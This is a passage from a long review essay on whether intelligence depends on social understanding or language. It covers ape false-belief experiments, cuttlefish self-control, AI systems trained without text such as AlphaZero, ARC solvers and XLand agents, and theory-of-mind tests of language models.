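Michael Tomasello, one of the researchers, attributes human intelligence to cultural learning. In his view, evolution gave children special skills for communicating, learning from others and understanding what others intend. Children use these skills to learn their group's language, techniques and number systems, and most other distinctively human abilities develop from this learning. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of these abilities. This account is probably the best support for the priority claim in research on animals, because it puts social understanding first and treats it as a cause of other abilities.

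However, the contrast is less clear than it appears from the averages. Children beat chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes. The averages were level only because 74% of the chimpanzees, but 23% of the children, used a stick to reach a reward in the remaining task, which consisted of a single trial. Without that task, the children would have been about five percentage points ahead on physical tasks overall. Without the three trials of learning from a demonstration, the social gap would shrink from 38 points to 20.

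Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that people may be unusually good at understanding hidden causes in general, which may include other people's thoughts. The researchers think it plausible that this ability first evolved for understanding people and only later extended to physical things, but their experiment could not test which came first.

The children had also been talking for about a year, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of language from those of social skill. It also did not follow the children as they grew, so it could not show that their social skills produced their later abilities. The most relevant result for machines may be that the chimpanzees scored half as high as the children on the social tasks but did about as well on most of the physical ones. Some physical reasoning therefore does not depend on humanlike social skill, although finding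 a reward under a cup is much simpler than designing an engine.

### Whether apes understand false beliefs

Chimpanzees understand something about other minds. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a game in which a chimpanzee and a competitor took turns choosing from three buckets. Both saw the experimenter hide one piece of food, but only the chimpanzee saw her hide another. When the competitor had chosen first, out of the chimpanzee's sight, the chimpanzee tended to avoid the food both had seen, apparently because it expected that food to be gone.

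To do this, a chimpanzee only needs to know what its competitor has seen. Understanding that someone believes something untrue seems harder, and apes repeatedly failed tests in which they had to show this by choosing food. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tried a test that required only looking. They showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans videos of a man in conflict with an apelike character called King Kong, while a camera tracked the apes' eyes.

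In one video, the man watched Kong hide in one of two haystacks. After the man left, Kong moved to the other haystack and then ran away. When the man came back and walked towards a point between the haystacks, an ape that understood his mistake should have looked at the first one, while an ape that only remembered where Kong had last hidden should have looked at the second. Other apes saw a version in which Kong changed haystacks before the man left, so the man expected to find him in the second.

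Of the 40 apes that watched one of these videos, 30 looked at either haystack during the man's approach, and 20 of those looked first at the one where he wrongly believed Kong to be. Chance alone would produce a result at least this uneven about 10% of the time. In a second experiment, Kong stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes. Of 22 apes, 17 looked first at the box where the man believed the stone to be, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The two experiments together gave much stronger evidence than either alone, but 29 of the apes took part in both.

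These results might mean that apes attribute false beliefs, but an ape could also succeed by following the rule that people search for things where they last saw them. To test this, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, made two screens that looked identical from a distance, but an ape could see through only one of them up close. Each of 47 apes got to know one screen and then watched a video in which the man hid behind a screen that looked the same while Kong moved and removed an object. The man behaved the same way for every ape, so the apes had only their own experience of the screen from which to infer whether he had seen Kong.

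Apes that knew the screen as opaque spent more time looking at the box where the man would falsely believe the object to be. The others showed no clear preference. This difference was statistically significant, but the scores came from only 30 apes. The groups did not differ in where they looked first, which was the measure behind the main 2016 result. Among the apes that knew the screen as opaque, seven looked first at the expected box and six at the other. Most of the apes had also taken part in the earlier study, so this was not an independent replication.

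The method also has a more general problem. The 2016 experiment was modelled on a test in which most of 20 two-year-olds seemed to anticipate an action based on a false belief. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) found that this test does not reliably lead children to predict actions at all, so it cannot show whether they understand false beliefs. A larger collaboration, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), tested for a simpler distinction, between an agent's knowledge and ignorance. Where the participants looked clearly showed this distinction in 703 adults, but not in 521 toddlers.

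*Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated* suggests that people in some of these tests look where the object was last. The only version that had worked reliably with people was one in which looking there is correct. The apes did not seem to use this strategy. In the versions where the last location was wrong, 10 of 16 apes looked first at the correct haystack and 9 of 12 at the correct box.

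In *Primates pass dynamically social anticipatory-looking false belief tests*, Kano, Call and Krupenye argue that doubts about the human studies should not automatically carry over to apes. The ape videos showed conflicts that the animals cared about, and similar tests have worked in several groups and with macaques. But in a different kind of test, monkeys fail to look longer when someone acts against her own false belief. Kano and his co-authors think the live scenes in those tests may not have held the monkeys' attention.

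A similar dispute followed a study of communication by Townrow and Krupenye (2025), which reported that bonobos pointed to hidden food more often when a human partner had not seen where it was. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, replies that the bonobos had already learned that an informed partner would give them the food even if they did nothing. When the partner was uninformed, doing nothing got them food in only a third of trials. They could therefore have learned when pointing was useful, without any idea of what the partner knew.

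Apes can probably predict at least some of a person's actions from what that person has seen, but it is unsettled whether they have any concept of belief. If they do, such a concept can exist without human language, and the difficulties of the Nicaraguan homesigners cannot mean that understanding false beliefs always requires language. If they don't, an animal can handle tools and competitors quite well without a concept of belief.

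### Octopuses and cuttlefish

Octopuses and cuttlefish are harder for the social hypothesis to explain than apes, which grow up with their mothers and usually live in groups. Most octopuses live alone, and cuttlefish form few lasting relationships. Both usually live for only a year or two, and their parents normally die too early to teach them anything. Yet a common octopus has about half a billion neurons, and both learn quickly in laboratories.

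Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021), in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, offered six cuttlefish a choice between a piece of prawn in a chamber that opened immediately and live shrimp, which they preferred, in a chamber that opened after a delay. An animal that took the prawn lost the shrimp. The cuttlefish's maximum waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, comparable to those of some large-brained vertebrates. When the shrimp chamber never opened, they took the prawn, so they were not merely slow to respond.

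The researchers then taught the cuttlefish that one of two signals led to food, and later switched which one did. Those that had waited longer for shrimp learned better. Six animals are too few to establish a general link between self-control and learning, but the experiment shows both abilities in an animal without a complex society.

Schnell and colleagues suggest that self-control helps cuttlefish find food safely. A cuttlefish spends much of its time camouflaged and exposes itself to predators when it moves to feed, so it may benefit from waiting for something worth the risk. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues (2019) gave a broader explanation in *Grow Smart and Die Young*. The ancestors of cuttlefish lost their protective shells, which left them more exposed to predators but also let them hunt in new places. Both changes would have favoured animals that could hide, escape and find food in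 flexible ways.

This explanation is hard to test because the shell disappeared long ago and other things changed too. These animals also have to deal with other minds. Cuttlefish must catch prey that tries to escape and avoid predators, and males compete for mates. Their intelligence is therefore evidence that animals can become intelligent without living in groups, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so without having to predict other animals.

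Whether an octopus is generally intelligent depends on the standard. Chollet's standard is how efficiently a system learns new skills. An octopus has some general intelligence by that standard, since it can solve problems its ancestors never encountered. But no experiment has shown an octopus or cuttlefish learning anything like the range of unrelated skills that people learn, so "flexible problem solving" seems a fairer description. That description also fits most social animals. Wolves and baboons live in groups but don't have human-level intelligence, so group life is clearly not enough to produce it, whether or not it is necessary.

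### Why engineers need not follow evolution

Even if Humphrey is right about why primate species became intelligent, it does not follow that an individual must master social life before it can reason about anything else. His argument also depends on how easy practical problems are in the wild. He remarks that even Einstein could not score above 100% in a school exam, meaning that there is no advantage in being cleverer than the hardest problem one faces. Gorillas evolved facing only the practical problems in their forest, but an engineer can reward a machine for solving problems as hard as she likes, even if the solutions would never have helped an animal reproduce.

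Humphrey argued that social life is so demanding because the problem changes in response to the animal's attempts to solve it. He thought a programmed machine could play the part of the other animal in a laboratory test. Groups of artificial agents that train one another can likewise provide opponents that improve, without any human contact. An engineer who accepted the social intelligence hypothesis could therefore still look for a substitute for interaction with people.

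Humphrey also thought that social intelligence has drawbacks, because people tend to treat physical things as if they could negotiate with them. A gambler who keeps betting on red because red keeps losing behaves as though the wheel will eventually give in. A machine that had never learned to deal with people might avoid some of these mistakes, although Humphrey suspected that the same habit helped people discover farming and chemistry.

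Tomasello's theory is harder to dismiss because it concerns how each child acquires knowledge, not only how the species evolved. But a child needs social skills partly because the knowledge is in other people's heads, and to get it she has to follow their gaze, guess their intentions and ask them questions. Engineers can copy recorded knowledge into a machine's training data. How much the machine must then learn about people depends on whether the records are ordinary text or, say, proofs and measurements.

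## Experiments with machines trained without human language

The direct way to test Lupyan and colleagues' prediction is to train one network with language and one without, then compare them on wordless tests of theory of mind, analogy and a wide range of other skills. A fair comparison would give both networks the same number of parameters, amount of computation and practice on the final tasks. Giving them the same information is harder. A million words about cooking and a million frames of kitchen video don't contain the same facts, and nobody knows how to translate one into the other without loss. The tests would also need to vary, because a network might manage one kind of puzzle without language and fail at everything else. No published experiment seems to meet all these conditions, but several meet some of them.

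### Pretraining on artificial data

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a network learns from general data before it practises a particular task. In 2022, Reid and colleagues found that a network got better at controlling simulated walking bodies if it had first learned to predict Wikipedia articles. This is odd, since Wikipedia contains very little about how to control a simulated body. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested whether the improvement came from the language.

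The researchers replaced Wikipedia with sequences from a Markov chain, a random process in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The chain had 100 symbols and randomly chosen probabilities, so the sequences had no meaning. The researchers then trained the network on twelve sets of recorded movements and scored how well it could move, averaging twenty runs for each set. The average score was 67.7 without pretraining, 69.9 after Wikipedia and 73.6 after the Markov chain.

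This comparison is probably the closest existing match to the ideal test, because the same network did the same wordless tasks after each kind of pretraining. Any benefit from Wikipedia apparently did not come from the content of the articles. But the tasks involved walking, and few people would expect language to matter much for that.

Other researchers use cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest kind, a row of cells that are either on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. Some rules soon produce a blank row, some produce patterns that repeat or look random, and a few produce complicated moving structures.

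Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network on each of many rules, then retrained only its input and output layers to predict how coloured shapes on a grid would change and to predict moves in games between strong chess players. Networks trained on complicated rules tended to do better than those trained on very simple ones, but networks trained on some of the most chaotic rules also did poorly. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that exposure to complexity may be all that is needed to create intelligence. Their evidence supports a much more modest claim, because nearly all the networks mastered the shape puzzles with enough practice, and the rules mainly affected how quickly they learned. The experiment also did not include a network trained on text.

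In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of computer-generated grids before training them on text in the usual way. Each grid had 144 cells with ten possible states, and a small random neural network served as the rule that produced each grid from the one before. Since each sequence had a different rule, a model could predict the next grid well only by working out the rule from the earlier grids.

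The grids seemed to help. In the main tests by Lee and colleagues, perplexity, which is lower when a model is less uncertain about the next piece of text, improved by about 4% to 6%. Models also reached a given level up to 1.6 times as fast. A preliminary stage of 164 million tokens of grids helped more than one of 1.6 billion tokens of text. The effect on reasoning was mostly small. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

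A later check explains much of this gain. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of the experiments and got a 5.4% improvement. They then greatly reduced the size of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. Both models improved, but the one without grids improved more, which closed the gap.

Stern and colleagues also fixed total computation, so that any used on artificial data was unavailable for text. Models trained only on text always predicted new text at least as well as those also trained on artificial data. This was true even with only 100 million tokens of text, roughly the amount of language a person might learn from, which the models had to go through repeatedly. Artificial data did help when the researchers added it to a small supply of text without taking computation away from the text, but this advantage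 had disappeared by one billion tokens. The models also gradually forgot what they had learned from the artificial data.

These results are evidence against artificial data as an easy substitute for text. But Stern and colleagues mostly measured how well a model predicts text, a test that a machine that designed excellent engines but knew no English would fail completely. The artificial data were also very simple, and a grid that follows one short rule contains far less to learn than a chemistry laboratory does.

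### Grid puzzles and a video model

Wordless tests of reasoning are a better measure for this purpose, and the best known is Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed area, or to extend a line until it hits something. The solver usually gets two attempts and must get every cell right.

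The original puzzles, from 2019, are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with the same format but harder rules. Solvers more often have to combine several rules or tell from the context which one applies. The designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues, 2025) compares a video-generating model with a language model of similar size on ARC-AGI-1. The researchers left both models' original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights on each task. The video model received each puzzle as pictures, and the language model received it as lists of numbers. The video model solved 16.75% of the puzzles and the language model 8%.

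The video model was also better at four of five games, including Sudoku and Connect 4. The language model was better only at finding a checkmate in one move, probably because people have written so much about chess. On mazes and shortest paths, the video model sometimes needed only a tenth as many examples as the language model. The two were about equally good at predicting one-dimensional cellular automata.

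Part of this advantage may come from the format, since a picture keeps neighbouring cells next to each other and a list of numbers does not. The video model had also been exposed to language. It had learned to generate videos from written descriptions, and Acuaviva and colleagues still had to give it a fixed piece of encoded text. Ordinary video also contains many people. The experiment therefore suggests that text is poor preparation for some spatial problems, but it can't show how a machine would perform without any exposure to language or people.

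### Small networks that solve ARC without text

Several research groups have trained networks on ARC puzzles without any text or video. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a network that learned from about 1,000 examples. It has 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest language models, and its two parts update at different speeds, an arrangement inspired by the brain. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), the network scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1.

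Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, got a better result from a simpler design. Her Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters in two layers and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It outscored several far larger language models of the time, although the leading language models have since solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual ARC competition, the model keeps a draft answer and a set of numerical working notes. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the draft, then revises the draft using the notes, and repeats this cycle up to sixteen times. It can therefore correct its earlier mistakes without putting anything into words.

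*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, 2025) describes an even smaller system, CompressARC, with about 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, CompressARC starts with a new, random network and trains it on that puzzle alone. The training penalizes complicated solutions to search for the shortest description of the example grids, on the principle that a short description has probably captured the rule. CompressARC solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking roughly twenty minutes for each on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

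Later checks make the first two results less impressive as evidence of general reasoning. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), the organization behind the competition reported that the larger network scored 32% on puzzles that were not public. The score hardly changed when its team replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary network of similar size. Repeatedly revising the answer mattered much more than that design. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise notes that the gains may come largely from repetition.

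The same analysis found that the network learned little that carried over from one puzzle to another. It had trained on many rotated and recoloured versions of the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, and it kept most of its score when trained on these alone. It also received a label identifying each puzzle, so it could not attempt a puzzle whose label was not in its training data. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the smaller model also depended on these labels and solved no puzzles when the researchers replaced the correct label with a blank or random one.

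The rules allow this, because every solver may study the examples. But a person can solve an unfamiliar puzzle in a minute or two, whereas these networks need a new round of training. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, they use data efficiently but are very narrow in scope. They do show that a machine can find some abstract rules without having learned any from text. However, Chollet designed the puzzles not to require language, so success on them is weak evidence about tasks where language might help more.

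### How AlphaZero learns

The most famous system to have learned without human examples is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). They gave it the rules and a network with random weights, so at first it played random moves. It then repeated the following steps:

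1. The network receives a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result.
2. A search explores possible continuations, spending most of its time on moves that look promising, and uses what it finds to revise the network's first impressions.
3. AlphaZero plays a move that the search favours, and continues against itself until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's preferences and its estimates move closer to the actual result.
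5. The improved network plays the next games.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search that looks ahead usually chooses better ones. The network is trained to imitate the search, so its suggestions improve, and the next search starts from those better suggestions. After 44 million games in nine hours, using about 5,000 specialized chips, AlphaZero was stronger than the best conventional chess program of the time.

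AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but it still arrived at many ideas that people use. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could predict many human chess concepts quite accurately from the network's internal activity. According to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*, the network first learned how much each piece is worth, then picked up basic opening knowledge in a short burst and refined it over hundreds of thousands of training steps. A machine can therefore learn some human concepts from the structure of the problem, without learning from people.

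In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested a different chess network, with 270 million parameters. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in later ones. They conclude that the network's representations become more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move. They may be right, but the later layers might instead drop information they no longer need, or store it in a form that such simple tests cannot detect.

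### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If AlphaZero has learned concepts that people lack, it should be possible to find and teach them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these were likely to involve something it had learned late in training.

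For each position, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines from the same search. They recorded the network's internal activity along each line as a long list of numbers, then looked for a simple pattern in these numbers that was stronger at every step of the better line than at the same step of the weaker ones. They treated any such pattern as a candidate for the idea behind the plan.

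Many of the candidate ideas were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only ideas that could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the idea, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. If this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, they counted the idea as teachable. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

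To filter for novelty, Schut and colleagues next tried to rebuild each candidate from patterns in the network's activity, first as it processed games by human grandmasters and then as it processed AlphaZero's own games. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match, which eliminated 27.1% of those remaining. Novelty here is therefore relative, and many of the ideas combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways.

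In one example, White moves a bishop to attack a knight, provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached immediately. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

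Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same ideas. They received no verbal explanation. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
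| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the thirteen ideas in the study, performance improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because there were only four participants and some puzzles may have been harder than others. They also accept that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. They assigned the puzzles to the two rounds at random but describe no control group that studied other AlphaZero games for the same length of time. Such a group would have shown whether the particular ideas mattered.

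Despite these doubts, the result is some evidence that a machine trained without human language can produce ideas that people can follow. It is not evidence of general intelligence. AlphaZero's learning method works for several games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the chess network cannot play Go.

### Agents trained in many worlds

DeepMind later tried to train a single agent on a much wider range of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional landscapes and games to play in them. Each agent receives a first-person view of the world and a goal expressed as a formal combination of simple conditions, such as being near a yellow pyramid while an opponent is not. The agents trained on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, often with or against other agents. As they improved,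 the training process selected new tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for them.

The researchers then tested the agents on games they had never practised, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least some reward in nearly all of them, apart from a few that people couldn't do either. This is a low standard, because an agent can earn some reward while playing badly. The agents often tried things until they reached a state that satisfied the goal, then stayed there. But after about half an hour of further training, they learned some difficult games that an untrained agent failed to learn at all.

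A later system, AdA, could learn within a task without any change to its weights. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) placed it in worlds with hidden rules. One rule, for example, was that a black cube and a yellow pyramid turned into something else when they touched. AdA had to find the rules by experiment over several attempts at each task. On new tasks, it improved about as fast as human players over a few minutes of play. It did better with a larger network, a longer memory and more varied training tasks.

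AdA is probably the best example so far of fairly general learning without human language. It could explore an unfamiliar world, work out how things behaved and use what it found. By Chollet's standard, this is more impressive than superhuman chess. But everything it learned was about moving and combining coloured objects, and it could not have proved a theorem or designed an engine. Since its training included nothing of that kind, we can't tell whether the same method would have worked on a much wider range of tasks.

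### Social training without people

Humphrey's argument about primates suggests that machines would learn more from dealing with other agents than from dealing with objects. OpenAI tested a similar idea in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Teams of simulated hiders and seekers played in a space with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders got a reward when nobody could see them, and the seekers got one when they could see a hider. The agents got no reward for using objects.

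At first the seekers chased the hiders. The hiders then learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to push a ramp against the wall and climb over. The hiders responded by taking the ramps into their shelter or locking them in place before the seekers could move. The seekers then did something the researchers had not expected, climbing onto a box and moving around on top of it until they could see into the shelter. Eventually the hiders learned to lock every object before building. Each strategy created a problem for the other team, so the researchers did not have to design a series of harder tasks.

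Baker and colleagues also tested whether playing hide-and-seek helped agents learn other tasks. They retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks, such as counting objects and building a shelter, and compared them with agents that started from scratch or had practised exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did better on three of the five, usually by a small margin. Most of what they had learned seems to have been specific to the game.

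In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023) argue that learning methods have become so good at absorbing data that the main difficulty is now generating new data worth learning from. Groups of interacting agents can generate such data, because competitors have to keep finding answers to one another's strategies and agents that copy one another can build on earlier discoveries. They find these processes throughout evolution and in human culture, and note that many successful AI systems already use them, including those for StarCraft II and the negotiation game Diplomacy.

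The other agents don't have to be human, so this argument supports the view that machines can reach general intelligence without first mastering human social understanding at least as much as it supports the view that they must master it first.

There is also a limit to how much agents can learn from interacting with each other. Opponents can make a problem harder, but they can only use what their world contains. In the hide-and-seek experiment, there was little left to discover once the hiders had learned to lock everything. Agents can also cycle through the same strategies, with each one beating the last but losing to an older one. For interaction to keep producing new kinds of problems, the world probably has to be rich enough for agents to build things nobody planned for, as people did when they invented money and writing.

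### Absolute Zero and self-made tasks

Machines can also invent their own exercises. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, describes a system in which one model both sets and solves problems about short computer programs. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A computer runs the code to check the answers. The model gets the highest reward for setting problems it can solve only occasionally, and none for problems it always or never solves.

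Zhao and colleagues started with language models that had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. They then trained the models further without any problems or solutions supplied by people, and the models became better at both programming and mathematics. This later stage looks like AlphaZero's method applied to general reasoning. Larger starting models gained more, with average improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 percentage points for models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

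The system therefore shows that a well-trained model can keep learning without a teacher, but not that its earlier training was unnecessary. A network with random weights would almost never write a program that runs, so it would have nothing to learn from. Someone might get around this by starting with a much simpler programming language, in which even random programs do something, and gradually making it richer. If a system trained that way became good at mathematics, that would be far stronger evidence for a route to general intelligence without human language.

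### Why these systems stayed narrow

None of the machines trained without text can do anything close to the range of things that an adult or a good language model can do. The range of the training data matters as well as its form, so the missing language may not fully explain this gap. A language model trained only on railway timetables would also be very narrow.

AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning a board game, so more computation would have made it better at that game and nothing else. Its lack of language is almost certainly not what kept it from general intelligence. The small ARC solvers had very little data and learned mainly about particular puzzles. Making them larger might not help unless they were also trained on many more kinds of problems.

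The XLand agents and AdA are harder cases. AdA improved with larger networks and more varied tasks, which suggests that it had not reached the limit of its method. More money might have produced a more general agent, but someone would have had to build the worlds. A simulation that taught chemistry, accounting and engine repair would take an enormous amount of programming, and the agent could not learn anything the programmers left out. Text already covers these subjects because people wrote about them for their own reasons. This supports the practical version of the priority claim, that language comes first because it is the cheapest source of varied knowledge, more than the causal version, that only language can build general intelligence.

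The causal version has hardly been tested, because these experiments barely measured the abilities that Lupyan and colleagues expect to suffer most without language. The hide-and-seek agents reacted to what their opponents did, but Baker and colleagues did not test whether they could predict the actions of an opponent with a false belief. ARC puzzles involve some analogy, but only between coloured grids. A better test would train agents like AdA with as much computation as a large language model, in worlds where other agents can be mistaken, and give half of them a shared language. If the agents without a language did worse even when both groups had the same facts, missing information could not fully explain the difference.

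## Tests of how well language models understand people

Researchers have hardly tested whether agents such as AdA understand other minds, but they have given language models many tests of this ability designed for children and adults. Language models learned from text in which people deceive and misunderstand one another, and often explain afterwards what they were thinking. The models may have learned social cognition from this text, or only the phrases people use in such situations.

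### Kosinski's tests and Ullman's changes

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass two kinds of false-belief task. One works like the story of the marble and the basket. In the other, a container is mislabeled, and the model has to predict what a person who reads the label will believe is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, for the later version of the study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks so that models could not have memorized them. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of training.

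One of his stories is about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, then had to complete sentences about her. When the sentence described Sam opening the bag and looking in, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. When the sentence was about what she believed was in the bag, it gave "chocolate" 99%. The model apparently distinguished the bag's contents from Sam's belief about them.

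Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story so that Sam had no reason to expect chocolate, but GPT-3.5 hardly changed its answer.

| Change to the story | Probability that GPT-3.5 gave to Sam believing "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None (Kosinski's version) | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her the bag contains popcorn | 97% |
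| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

The answers also depended on irrelevant details. In the transparent version, Ullman had the model complete a sentence about which food Sam was delighted to find, and its most likely answer was popcorn. An accidental extra space in the story switched the answer to chocolate. In another story, Mark moved a cat from a basket to a box before going to work, and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark himself would think the cat was still in the basket. It seemed to have learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

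Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplication questions correctly but cannot multiply 213 by 261, it has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply.

The Ullman variations raise a fair objection to GPT-3.5, but its failures may have had several causes. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story a little at a time. They found that models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognize its contents. This explanation does little to defend the models, because that inference is a basic part of understanding people.

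### A comparison with 1,907 people

Ullman assumed that his changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave similarly altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of them. The GPT models also did badly. People and models may both have followed a familiar script or overlooked physical details such as transparency.

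The main part of the study used five established tests. About fifty people took each test, and each model took it in fifteen separate chats. Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for the published tests to check that the models were not just repeating answers from their training data.

| Test | GPT-4 compared with people | GPT-3.5 compared with people | LLaMA2-70B compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
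| False beliefs | Both nearly perfect | Both nearly perfect | Both nearly perfect |
| Hints | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Strange stories, such as those about misdirection | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

The faux pas results were misleading. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. GPT-4 recognized that Jill would feel hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story did not specify this, which the test counts as wrong. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 answered every question of this kind correctly, which suggests that it could make the inference but had avoided committing to an answer.

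The original test made LLaMA2-70B, a model from Meta, look more capable than it was, while making another model look less capable. The correct answer was always that the speaker did not know, and further tests suggested that LLaMA2-70B was biased towards giving that answer whatever the story implied.

### Results for newer models

Models have since become much better at standard false-belief tasks. One experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let one's own knowledge affect predictions about someone who lacks it. Models had to estimate how likely a person was to look for an object in the blue container where she had left it, after somebody else had moved it. GPT-5 put the probability at about 100%, whether or not it was told the object's real location. The older GPT-4o put it at about 77%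 when told the real location and only 43% when not, a difference that is hard to explain as the result of any sensible theory of other people's minds.

Models still struggle in less predictable situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a role-playing test in which models state their characters' thoughts before each line of dialogue. Even strong models did worse than people, particularly at understanding false beliefs. A model can therefore get a perfect score on short stories about containers and still lose track of who believes what in a longer exchange.

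### Predicting what someone will do and using the prediction

Most of these tests have a model predict what someone thinks or will do, but dealing with people also requires acting on such predictions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. They found that language models that can predict others may still fail to adapt to them, whereas we usually assume that a person who can make such predictions will use them.

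In one experiment, models played a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. They gained a point for each win and lost a point for each loss. The researchers used one prompt (the written instructions a model receives) to get the model's move and another to get its prediction of the opponent's move.

A 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 predicted its opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had always played the move that beat its prediction, it would have finished only 0.05 points per round behind perfect play. Instead it finished 0.97 points behind, and random choices would have left it 1 point behind. The best language model in this test finished 0.54 points behind. A simple program that recorded past moves and rewards finished only 0.08 points behind, although it had no language and no concept of an opponent.

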